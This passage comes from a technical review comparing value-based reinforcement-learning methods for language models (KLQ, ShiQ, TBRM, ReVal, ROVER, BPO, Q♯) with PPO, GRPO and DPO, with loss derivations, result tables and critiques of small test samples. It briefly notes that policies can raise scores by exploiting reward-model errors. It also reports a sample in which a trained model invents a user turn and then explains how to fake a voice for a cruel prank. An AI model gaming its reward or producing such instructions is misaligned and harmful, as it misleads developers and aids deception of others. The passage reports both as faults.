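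A model judge, GPT-4o mini, then compared the final answers. KLQ won more often than PPO at every penalty strength on both tasks, most clearly on summaries with a strong penalty. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts. GPT-4o mini judged each pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the answer shown first but doesn't add new evidence about the models. With 32 independent prompts, a true win rate of 50% could plausibly produce observed rates from about 33% to 67%. The intervals Brown and colleagues plot look narrower partly because they are 80% intervals. The comparisons also used the same prompts at every penalty strength, so a set that happened to suit KLQ would have favoured it throughout.

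Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's better-founded treatment of the KL penalty made its answers generalise better. Their own measurements give this little support, since KLQ got no more reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model. The answers might still differ in ways that neither reward nor distance measures, such as length. Model judges often favour longer answers, and the comparison controlled for answer order but not for length.

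### ShiQ's changes to the Bellman loss

ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", came from Clavier and colleagues, mostly at the Canadian language-model company Cohere. Unlike KLQ, it learns from a fixed set of answers, each with a reward. The researchers derived it by changing the soft Bellman equation in three steps. In the table, ℓ is a token's logit, v is the log of the summed exponentials of all logits in a state, and a prime marks the next state.

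| Change | Condition that the loss enforces | Fault removed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Q = r + β log Σ π_ref exp(Q′/β) | |
| Direct sampling | βℓ = r + β log π_ref + βv′ | Generating text requires two models |
| Shift | β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) = r + β(v′ − v′_ref) | Training changes the model even when there is no reward |
| Multi-step target | β(v − v_ref) = sum of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the rest of the answer | Reward moves back only one token per update |

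Direct sampling also lets developers use the usual sampling controls, such as temperature, without adapting them to a combination of two models.

At the first update, the log ratios are all zero and v equals v_ref, so with the multi-step target, every token has a residual of 1 if the answer's reward is 1. Under the one-step condition, only the last token would have a residual of 1, and the rest would have 0.

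The drawback of this simplicity is that ShiQ stores the value of a state in the overall level of its logits, v. Its solution satisfies V(s) = β(v − v_ref), so v has to rise by 1/β for each unit of value. The best settings of β on one dataset were between 0.0075 and 0.03, so a state worth 1 needs v to rise by between 33 and 133. If the network cannot shift its logits that far, some of the expected reward stays in the residual, and training raises the probability of the recorded answer even if that answer earns only an average reward.

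A rival method called *contrastive policy gradient* (CoPG), which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, avoids the problem. It takes two answers y and y′ to one prompt and minimises

[ R(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − R(y′) + β log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) ]²

The prompt's value is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Like ShiQ, CoPG can use old text, but it needs pairs of answers and treats each whole answer as one action. *Direct reward optimisation* (DRO) also works with whole answers. It needs only one answer per prompt, but in its original form it trains a separate network to estimate the prompt's value.

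### Small tests with known solutions

Clavier and colleagues first used problems small enough to compute the best policy. One had three actions with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the best policy chooses them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. ShiQ and CoPG both learned this policy from recorded data, ShiQ slightly faster. DPO learned a different one because the better action always won in the simulated preferences. DPO assumes that the better action wins with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. Real annotators disagree, so the test exaggerates this weakness.

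The second problem was a grid of 25 squares. When the only reward was 7 points at the goal, every method learned to reach it. When the goal was worth 3 points and another square was worth 4, only ShiQ consistently collected both. It found the goal first and the other square later.

This result depends on the information each method received. A path through both squares earns 7 points and a path that misses the 4 points earns 3, so a method that scores whole paths could learn the difference if it received the totals. Clavier and colleagues say that DPO and CoPG failed because they relied only on paths with a terminal reward. The grid therefore illustrates the benefit of knowing where a reward occurred, which ShiQ can use. It is weaker evidence that ShiQ's loss learns better from the same information.

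### ShiQ on helpfulness and harmlessness

In the larger tests, Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. Every 50 training steps, the model answered the same 128 validation prompts, and a reward model scored the answers.

ShiQ and CoPG did about equally well on all these data, both in reward and in distance from the reference model. ShiQ did so without information about which answers belonged together. DPO and DRO reached lower rewards on the Anthropic data. On UltraFeedback, DPO's rewards were similar to ShiQ's, but its model had moved much further from the reference model.

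The comparison with DPO is uneven because ShiQ and CoPG trained on numerical rewards, while DPO used only which answer was better. Training on scores is an advantage when the test is another score. DRO also trained on the scores, but the experiment used a version without the original's separate value network, so its lower reward may not reflect how well full DRO performs. The experiments did not include PPO.

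Clavier and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, and the results supported two of them. Without the shift, training began with a higher loss and ended with lower rewards. Without multi-step targets, the reward did not spread properly through the answer. They did not test the version without direct sampling because running two models would have taken too many resources.

They also tried a version that squares one residual for the whole answer, as TBRM does, instead of one for every token. It performed as well as full ShiQ, so the experiment gives no evidence that ShiQ's separate condition for every token helped for single replies with one reward at the end. ShiQ can still learn from single scored answers without a critic, which is useful when an archive has no preference pairs.

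### Function calling over several turns

An assistant that has to complete a series of requests can receive rewards during the conversation. BFCL-V3, a benchmark of this kind, requires a model to call software functions over several turns and checks whether the calls had the right outcome. Clavier and colleagues gave a reward for each turn and compared ShiQ with multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. All three improved, and ShiQ reached the highest reward.

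The two competing methods learned from the total reward for each conversation, whereas ShiQ learned from the reward for each turn. The version of ShiQ with fewer residuals, one per turn in this test, again did as well as the full method. So the gain seems to come from assigning rewards to turns, not from valuing individual tokens.

The benchmark had only 200 examples, 40 of them in the test set. If each test example were graded pass or fail, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Clavier and colleagues also picked the best of three values of β for each method, apparently on those same 40 examples. Function calls also favour ShiQ's loss, because the same call usually returns the same result. People reply less predictably, which brings back the double-sampling problem, so the lead may not carry over to conversation.

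### Later comparisons with PPO and GRPO

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, provide the comparison with PPO that the ShiQ experiments lack. They wanted to test their own method, GN-IVO, and included two forms of soft Q-learning among the baselines: DRO, and OREO, which extends DRO with a value estimate at every token. Another baseline, RLOO, is a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. These are the average rewards on the test prompts:

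| Method | Assistant, Qwen 1.5B | Assistant, Llama 3B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| DPO on fresh answers | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| DRO | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.83 | 3.10 |
| OREO | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 2.72 |
| RLOO | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.47 | 3.18 |
| GRPO | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.15 | 2.34 |
| GN-IVO | 1.65 | 3.37 | 2.42 | 3.35 |

DRO beat PPO in all four columns and DPO in three. OREO beat PPO in two columns, lost to it in the other two, and scored below DRO in all four. DRO, which does no bootstrapping, is thus the better of the two Q-learning baselines. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training an accurate value network for every token.

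The table is a rough guide, since each entry is the best of three training runs, chosen by its score on the test set. RLOO and GRPO are similar methods, yet their scores differ by more than a point on the Qwen summaries, and their order reverses on the assistant task. A gap like the one between DRO and PPO could therefore come from the settings as easily as from how the methods work.

GN-IVO learns values for partial answers without bootstrapping or a critic. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the method cuts them all off after a randomly chosen number of tokens. For each beginning it computes ρ, the probability under the policy in training divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. It then minimises

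−Σᵢ wᵢ log( ρᵢ / Σⱼ ρⱼ )

where the weights w are a softmax of the final rewards divided by β. Beginnings that led to high rewards become more likely relative to the rest of the group. A version that used only complete answers scored lower in three of the four columns, with 2.56 against 3.37 in the largest case, and slightly higher in the fourth. This is better evidence for credit within an answer than the ShiQ experiments offer, although it comes from a method that is not Q-learning in the algorithmic sense.

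GN-IVO's high rewards may also come partly from a looser constraint. After every update, the new policy replaces the old one in the denominator of ρ, so the method penalises distance from the previous round's policy, not from the original model. If each round reached its target exactly, n rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by n. Average reward alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from better learning and how much from moving further from the original model.

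Other researchers try to assign credit to individual tokens within DPO. *Se-DPO* (2026) notes that people's judgements often depend on a few tokens, while standard DPO gives the log ratios of all tokens equal weight. It instead derives a weight for each token from the model's own implicit reward, and needs no additional model. If this works well, it would weaken one argument for replacing DPO with Q-learning, though not the argument that DPO needs paired data.

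### What a higher score means in use

In nearly all these experiments, "better" means a higher average score from a learned reward model, usually of the same kind that supplied the training rewards. This is a fair test of how well a method optimises its training goal, but a weaker test of the answers themselves, because a policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model, which they say is rare in practice, and that its only protection against a flawed one is the KL penalty.

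None of the comparisons of KLQ, ShiQ and GN-IVO with rival methods uses human ratings, whereas people compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's. The samples are also small. If the rewards of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 128 prompts has a standard error of 0.09, and repeated checks during training give each method many chances to score well by chance.

For a developer who already uses PPO, KLQ seems about equally good. In models of 1 billion parameters, it takes the same time to train and earns about the same reward, with a simpler loss. ShiQ offers more of an advantage over DPO, since it can learn from single scored answers and from rewards at known points in a conversation. Q-learning is usually said to get more out of text that the model has already generated, but these experiments don't test that claim against PPO. KLQ discards its text after each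 round, and Clavier and colleagues trained only on fixed datasets, although their loss allows a mixture of old and new answers.

In a few printed samples from the ShiQ experiments, the prompt comes from a user who wants to fake a voice and tell somebody on holiday that their dog has died. After 600 training steps, the ShiQ model's response discourages the prank, but then continues with an invented reply from the user and a further answer to it. Samples from the DPO, CoPG and DRO models do the same. In one DRO sample, the invented user eventually asks how to fake a voice, and the model gives instructions. One prompt is not enough to rank the methods, but a person using any of these models would notice this fault, which the average rewards do not show.

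## Experiments on mathematics: Q-learning against PPO and GRPO

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so a higher score means more correct answers, not just higher ratings from a learned reward model. Fresh solutions are easy to sample, which suits policy gradients, but Yang and colleagues list better sample efficiency and off-policy learning among the potential benefits of value-based methods. Those benefits should matter most for long solutions, which can take much longer to generate than to train on.

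Two methods from 2024, DQO (direct Q-function optimisation) and OREO, applied soft Q-learning to multi-step reasoning. As Yuan and colleagues describe them, both train a separate value network V alongside the language model and minimise the square of a residual. In its one-step form, the residual for each token is

V(s) + β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − r(s, a) − V(s′)

It is zero everywhere if π is the best policy and V is its value function. The drawback is the extra network for V, which GRPO had just removed from policy gradient training. Later methods took the value from the language model's own logits.

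### One residual for a whole answer

TBRM (trajectory Bellman residual minimisation), the method of Yuan and colleagues, starts from the soft Bellman equation for logits. Dividing it by β and moving everything to one side gives the residual of a single token:

δ = ℓ(s, a) − r(s, a)/β − log π_ref(a | s) − v(s′)

Here v is again the log of the summed exponentials of all logits in a state. Since ℓ(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s), the residual is also

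δ = log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − r(s, a)/β + v(s) − v(s′)

Summed over an answer, the values cancel as they did for DPO, leaving only that of the prompt x. With R for the reward of the complete answer y, TBRM minimises

[ v(x) + log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − R/β ]²

DPO and CoPG remove the prompt's value by comparing two answers. TBRM learns it instead, so one answer per prompt is enough.

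The cancellation also removes the bootstrapping, since the loss no longer contains an estimate for any later state. Training needs only the final reward, and credit doesn't have to pass backwards one token at a time. But every token in an answer now receives the same correction, as in GRPO, including the correct lines before a mistake. Training can separate those lines from the mistake only over many answers that share a beginning, which long solutions rarely do.

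TBRM changes v(x) and the policy together, whereas ordinary Q-learning holds the target fixed during an update. Yuan and colleagues defend this choice with a small example in which two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner can choose between two sets of logits, (0, 0) and (10, 0). If the learner holds the old value fixed, it never leaves (0, 0), while the joint loss selects the better set, (10, 0). The example allows no logits between these two sets, so it does not show that a network taking small steps would get stuck.

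### TBRM's results

Yuan and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on about 17,400 competition problems with whole-number answers. Each run had 760 steps of 128 prompts, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. PPO generated one answer per prompt and GRPO four, and TBRM ran with both numbers. These are the average percentages correct over six benchmarks:

| Method | Answers per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
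|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With four answers per prompt, TBRM beat GRPO by 1.3 points on the 7B model and 0.8 points on the 1.5B model. Every method improved the 7B model by at least 16 points, so the choice of method mattered much less than whether the model was trained at all.

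The lead over GRPO is also small compared with the noise. The largest gain at 7B was 2.4 points on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a US school competition, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On three of the benchmarks the models answered each question only once, and a score near 80% on the 500 questions of MATH500 has a standard error of 1.8 points. Yuan and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

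With one answer per prompt, TBRM took 22.5% less time per step than PPO and used less memory because it has no critic. GRPO has no critic either, and the two methods used similar resources when both had four answers per prompt. TBRM with one answer ran 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO with four, but scored 0.8 to 1.3 points lower.

The learning rates may have favoured TBRM, which used 2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, against 1 × 10⁻⁶ for PPO's policy. The paper does not state GRPO's rate. With the usual Adam optimiser, the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the model, whatever the scale of the loss. When the number of updates is fixed, a method that makes larger updates can score higher just because the others would need more updates to reach the same score.

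### ReVal: a calibrated start and a replay buffer

TBRM generated new answers for every update in these tests, although its theory allows training on old ones. *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReVal, which adds a replay buffer and changes the loss.

The change to the loss concerns the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and the log ratio is zero. TBRM's residual is then v(x) − R/β. Even if every reward is zero, the residual is v(x), an arbitrary number left over from pretraining, and the model starts to change for no reason. ReVal measures the value relative to the reference model:

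[ v(x) − v_ref(x) + log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − R/β ]²

This is ShiQ's multi-step condition applied once, at the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe ReVal as combining stepwise signals with the final outcome, but the stepwise terms cancel in the sum, as they do in TBRM.

They also claim that, with zero reward, the reference model does not minimise TBRM's loss. This is wrong if the network can shift its logits freely, because subtracting v(x) from every logit at the first token makes the residual zero for every answer and leaves all probabilities unchanged. In practice, though, when Wang and colleagues trained TBRM with the reward fixed at zero, the policy drifted away from the reference model and did not return.

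In the main experiments, each round generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts, 1,024 in total. ReVal made one update on these and another on a random batch from the buffer, which held the latest 5,120 answers. The average answer therefore contributed to about two updates. Training lasted 650 rounds, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. These are the average percentages correct over seven benchmarks:

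| Model | Before training | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

ReVal leads GRPO by 2.2 points on the smaller model and 1.2 points on the larger, 7B model. Half of the 7B lead comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the lead on the six mathematics benchmarks alone is 0.7 points. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The 7B model scored 12.8% before training, 20.4% after GRPO and 24.8% after ReVal. Scores below the guessing rate suggest that many responses had no usable answer, so ReVal may have taught the model to finish in the required format more often rather than to reason better about science.

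### What reusing answers contributes

Wang and colleagues tested data reuse most directly by training on a single prompt at a time. They chose a hard, a medium and an easy problem, which the model initially solved in 10%, 40% and 68% of attempts. ReVal made one, two, four or eight updates after each round of generation, and GRPO made one. On the hard problem, ReVal took 9 rounds to reach a score of 95, while GRPO took 33. ReVal reduced the number of rounds 3.6-fold on the hard problem, 4.1-fold on the medium one and 5.2-fold on the easy one, an average of 4.3-fold.

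This speed-up is measured in rounds of generation, not time or updates. If ReVal made eight updates in each of its 9 rounds, it made 72 updates against GRPO's 33. A model trained on one problem can also succeed by memorising the solution, so the test shows how quickly a method exploits its data but not how well the result carries over to other problems.

The other test of reuse generated only one answer per prompt. ReVal reached its best average score on the seven benchmarks after 470 rounds, and GRPO after 580. ReVal took about 6.2 hours and GRPO 7.5, which Wang and colleagues report as a saving of 18%. They attribute the 470 rounds to the version with eight updates per round, but the reported times do not fit that. Both totals imply about 47 seconds per round. Seven extra updates at the reported 2.8 seconds each should add 20 seconds to every ReVal round, so ReVal would need about 8.6 hours,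 longer than GRPO. With one extra update per round, it would save about 14% of the time.

GRPO is also a poor baseline when there is only one answer per prompt. The formula for its advantage then gives zero divided by zero, so the software must have used some substitute, which the paper doesn't describe. ReVal's lead of 4.8 points on AIME in this setting may therefore be due more to GRPO lacking a group than to replay.

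The runs in the main table do not separate the effect of the value-based loss from that of the additional updates, because ReVal made two updates per round while GRPO and TBRM made one. Isolating the loss would require GRPO with two updates or ReVal with one, and isolating the buffer would require ReVal with two updates on fresh answers only. The closest evidence is the single-prompt test, which includes ReVal with one update per round, but Wang and colleagues give its result only as a curve.

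Policy gradients with clipping can also use an answer more than once. In the KLQ experiments, PPO made four passes over each batch, twice ReVal's average. ReVal differs in using older text, though only modestly older, because its buffer covers just the last five rounds. It shows that a model can learn mathematics from slightly old answers with a value-based loss, but it does not test whether a model could learn from an archive written by a very different model.

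### Why TBRM wins in one paper and loses in the other

Both papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks with the same names. Yuan and colleagues found TBRM 1.3 points ahead of GRPO, while the scores from Wang and colleagues put it 1.6 points behind. The setups differed in several ways:

| Setting | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DAPO | DeepScaleR |
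| Maximum answer length | 2,048 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| TBRM's learning rate | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GRPO's KL penalty | 0.001 | None |

Answer length probably doesn't explain the reversal at 7B, because Wang and colleagues report that this model's answers averaged around 600 tokens, well below either limit. Their 1.5B model, which is not the one Yuan and colleagues used, gave answers of about 5,000 tokens, so length could matter more there. TBRM adds up the log ratios of all tokens, so small changes in a long answer can produce a large residual.

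Tuning is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, less than half the rate used for TBRM in its own paper. Their GRPO also had a higher upper clipping limit and a correction for numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Sampling eight answers per prompt also gives GRPO a more accurate average to compare each answer with, whereas TBRM doesn't compare answers within a group.

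The evaluations also differed. Wang and colleagues used at most 100 problems from each benchmark and averaged over 16 answers to each problem. Without repeated runs, chance could also account for much of a difference of this size. Each method did best in the paper that introduced it, which is common when researchers know their own method's settings better than its rivals'. Together, the two papers suggest that TBRM and GRPO perform about equally well.

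### The gradient of the loss

The small differences are less surprising once the loss is written as an update. Let b(x) stand for v(x) in TBRM and for v(x) − v_ref(x) in ReVal. A step that reduces half the squared residual moves the parameters, up to a factor of 1/β, in the direction

[ R − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − βb(x) ] · [ ∇log π(y | x) + ∇v(x) ]

Multiplying the first bracket by ∇log π gives a policy gradient in which the return is the reward minus the KL penalty and the baseline is βb(x). If the current model wrote the answer, this term equals the gradient of the RLHF objective on average. Multiplying the same bracket by ∇v(x) gives a term that trains the baseline, as a critic's loss would. This is the equivalence that Schulman and colleagues proved, applied to whole answers. Wang and colleagues omit ∇v(x) from their version of the gradient, so it doesn't show the term that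 trains the value.

Suppose the four thank-you notes form one group, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. At the start of training, these are the multipliers on ∇log π:

| Method | Each "Many thanks" | "Many regrets" |
|---|---|---|
| ReVal with rewards of 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TBRM with β = 0.002 and v(x) = 10 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| ReVal with the group's average reward subtracted | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO | 0.58 | −1.73 |

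Because calibration starts ReVal's baseline at zero, a wrong answer initially teaches the model nothing. Once the policy has moved away from the reference model, a wrong answer mostly pulls it back instead of lowering that answer's probability. TBRM has almost the same problem at first, because v(x) would have to rise to 375 for its baseline to equal the average reward of 0.75.

At 7B, ReVal learned well only after Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward, as GRPO does. Rewards of +1 and −1 did not help and could make results worse. Subtracting the average makes the rewards in a group add up to zero, so the ∇v(x) terms for that prompt cancel. The first update is then exactly a policy gradient with the group average as its baseline. GRPO's first update differs only in also dividing by the standard deviation, which scales every multiplier in this group by 2.3.

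The 7B run also needed regular resets of the reference model. As the policy moves away from π_ref, the log ratio grows and offsets more of the reward, so the updates shrink. Without resets, the scores stopped improving after about 200 steps. Replacing the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps worked best. Immediately after each reset, ReVal's update on fresh answers is again an ordinary policy gradient. As in GN-IVO, resets also let the model move further from where it began.

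The value-based loss and the policy gradient differ more when trained on old answers. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unbiased only if the baseline's contribution averages to zero. This holds for text from the current policy but generally not for text from a buffer, where errors in v(x) can push the policy in the wrong direction. The squared loss still has the right solution, provided the data cover enough answers and v(x) can reach the right level. Neither paper reports a measurement of v(x), so it is unclear how close the models' v(x) came to that level.

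One experiment suggests that the value term is useful. Wang and colleagues removed it and fitted the log ratio directly to the centred reward divided by β. At β = 0.02, this version became unstable, with gradients around 10,000, while ReVal remained stable under the same conditions. The instability is unsurprising, because the log ratio cannot always reach its target. If half of the answers to a prompt are correct, each correct answer has a centred reward of 0.5, so fitting the target exactly would make it e²⁵ times as probable. But if the correct answers already have half of the total probability, their combined probability can at most double. The value term accounts for the part of the target that the log ratio cannot reach.

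### ROVER and the values of a random policy

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with an average over all tokens. Its method, ROVER, starts from the values of a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random. The paper proves that always choosing the token with the highest such value leads to a correct answer whenever one exists. A token's value is positive if a correct answer can follow it and zero otherwise, so a model that chooses tokens with positive values can always still reach a correct answer. The proof requires that rewards be either 0 or a fixed positive amount and that each token fully determine the next state.

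The theorem helps little with real text because the values are so small. If exactly one ten-token continuation is correct, a random choice among 128,000 tokens finds it about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. No network could reliably learn a value that small from samples. ROVER also chooses tokens through a softmax of the values, with a temperature of 1 in the experiments. With the true values, this softmax would make nearly all tokens equally likely. He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the softmax policy's performance, but at this temperature and with a large vocabulary the bound is close to zero or negative.

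ROVER's practical method is quite different. It defines the Q-value as the temperature times log(π/π_old), where π_old is the policy that generated the current batch. Every token's target is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, plus the average Q-value over all possible next tokens. At the start of each batch, π equals π_old, so all Q-values are zero. The first update on each batch is therefore also a policy gradient with the group's average reward as its baseline.

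The second part of the target matters once the policy has moved. It falls when unlikely next tokens have become even less likely, so it discourages the model from narrowing its choices. He and colleagues tested this by varying the weight of this part in a 4-billion-parameter model. Without it, the variety of the model's choices collapsed and its answers became shorter. Weights between 0.2 and 1 worked about equally well, and a weight of 5 did worse. Unlike the losses in TBRM and ReVal, this loss still contains an estimate for the next state, which has a measurable effect, although it is not an estimate of the best continuation.

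These are the average percentages correct on the first attempt, over six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 28.8 |
| PPO | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| GRPO | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 34.8 | 41.1 |
| ROVER | 36.5 | 48.4 |

ROVER beat the best baseline by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 7.3 on the larger. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether its advantage grows with size or the 8B baselines had unsuitable settings.

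The gain was larger when a model had many attempts at each problem. ROVER's share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 16.8 percentage points higher than the best baseline's, averaged over three competition sets. The baselines beat the untrained model on the first attempt but eventually fell below it as the number of attempts grew, because their answers had become too similar.

He and colleagues saw the same effect in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on 1,024 puzzles. After about 400 steps, ROVER overtook GRPO and two variants designed to preserve variety. It also found more distinct solutions, including 17 equations for one puzzle, compared with GRPO's 3.

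### A test on a 30-billion-parameter model

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, tested a related idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Their method, BPO, starts from a squared residual for the whole answer, much like TBRM's. However, its values describe the policy μ that generated the answers, not the best policy, and μ also replaces the reference model. BPO needs no critic, because the token advantages in an answer add up to the final reward minus the prompt's average reward. Song and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solution as a separate problem at every token, in which the policy maximises the advantage minus a KL penalty.

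They then simplify the loss for practical use. The main approximation keeps the residual at the value it had when π equalled μ, which leaves only the reward minus the average. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, the result is GRPO's advantage. The final loss is GRPO with one change. In place of the ratio π/μ, each token has the weight

(1.1 − μ) / (1.1 − π)

capped at 3. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, GRPO's ratio is 10, far above the clipping limit, so GRPO stops encouraging the token. BPO's weight is only 1.008, so the token can continue to gain. BPO is therefore a policy gradient method that borrows its derivation from Bellman equations.

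All methods trained for 400 steps on English problems from the DAPO set, with 16 answers per prompt and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. These are the average scores on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 39.5 |
| GSPO | 43.5 |
| DPPO | 46.4 |
| CISPO | 47.4 |
| BPO | 50.5 |

Song and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same competitions, which inflates all the best-checkpoint scores. At the end of training, BPO scored 49.4 and DPPO, the next best method, scored 45.5.

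The four competing methods all use policy gradients and differ mainly in how they limit or reweight updates, yet their scores span 7.9 points. TBRM and ReVal beat GRPO, their main baseline, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, but GRPO scored lowest of the four. Neither the TBRM paper nor the ReVal paper tested GSPO, DPPO or CISPO, so their results do not show that a value-based loss would beat the better policy gradient methods.

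## Tests of separately trained value functions

The accuracy of the values inside TBRM and ReVal is unknown, but researchers can test a separate value network directly. They stop an answer partway, have the model finish it many times, and compare the share of correct endings with the network's prediction. An accurate value network could steer a frozen model or act as a critic while the model trains.

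### Steering a frozen model

During generation, a program can apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty by adding Q(s, a)/β to the reference model's logit for each candidate token, much as ILQL does.

The result depends on which model the Q-values assume will finish the answer. Controlled decoding (CD, 2023) uses the average reward that the reference model would earn if it finished the answer unaided. In the film-review example, CD therefore favours "was" (0.5) over "wasn't" (0.1), as single-step reinforcement learning does. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) moved closer to the best policy's values by completing the text with a model that had already been through preference training. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how to compute the best policy's values from the reference model alone.

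In the soft Bellman equation, exp(V(s)/β) is the reference model's average of exp(Q(s, a)/β). If each token fully determines the next state, the equation can be substituted into itself until the answer ends, which leaves

Q(s, a) = β log E[ exp(R/β) ]

where R is the total reward still to come and E averages over the reference model's own completions. Q♯ therefore needs no maximum and no bootstrapping. It learns the distribution of final rewards by ordinary supervised training and applies the formula afterwards, so a developer can change β without retraining. In the film-review example at β = 0.1, "wasn't" has a value of 0.77 and beats "was". At β = 0.5 its value is only 0.25, because the penalty for insisting on a rare ending outweighs the reward.

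The formula does not hold when other people or tools add unpredictable text. At β = 0.1, it would give the booking assistant's question a value of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.8, as if the model could choose whether the user replies.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the distribution is a single number, the reference model's chance of success. At β = 0.1, the formula converts it as follows:

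| Reference model's chance of success | Soft Q-value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank tokens in the same order, so on mathematics Q♯ and CD differ only in how strongly they favour the better tokens. Q♯ multiplies a token's reference probability by almost exactly its chance of success, which by Bayes' rule gives the reference model's behaviour in the cases where it answers correctly. CD divides that chance by β and multiplies the reference probability by the exponential of the result. For two tokens with success chances of 0.9 and 0.6, Q♯ raises the odds of the better token over the other by a factor of 1.5, and CD raises them by a factor of 20.

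### What Q♯ gained and what it cost

Zhou and colleagues steered Llama models with a value network of 1 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each training question, labelled them right or wrong, and dropped questions where all 16 had the same label. In a second round, the steered model began each answer and the reference model finished it, so that the network also learned from the kind of text it would meet in use. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage correct with one answer per question, and the KL divergence from the reference model:

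| Test and model | Unsteered | CD | Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Steering helped most on GSM8K with the weaker model, but CD achieved nearly all of that gain. Q♯ had a clearer benefit in staying much closer to the reference model, as expected from the difference in their formulas. The same small network also raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. These gains are modest, since a score near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The mathematics tests did not include PPO or GRPO.

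A smaller test did include policy gradients. In it, GPT-2 models had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. After next-token training, the models picked a branch at random, so with d branches they were right one time in d. Further training with a policy gradient or a variant of DPO left accuracy at or below that level, while Q♯ came close to 100%. CD did about as well as Q♯, so the result favours a separate value network but doesn't show that the network has to learn the best policy's values.

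To limit computation, Q♯ evaluates only the reference model's 20 most probable tokens, all in one extra pass of the small network. That pass still does the arithmetic for 20 tokens, which by parameter count is about 2.5 times the arithmetic of the 8-billion-parameter model, but less than a third of the arithmetic of the 70-billion-parameter model. When a program generates a single answer, the delay may be much shorter than these ratios suggest, because most of the time is spent loading weights.

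The value network was also useful for grading finished answers. Picking the answer it scored highest out of eight unsteered answers raised Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K from 69.1% to 85.9%. A plain majority vote among eight answers, which needs no value network, reached 85.8%.

### Ranking blocks of text

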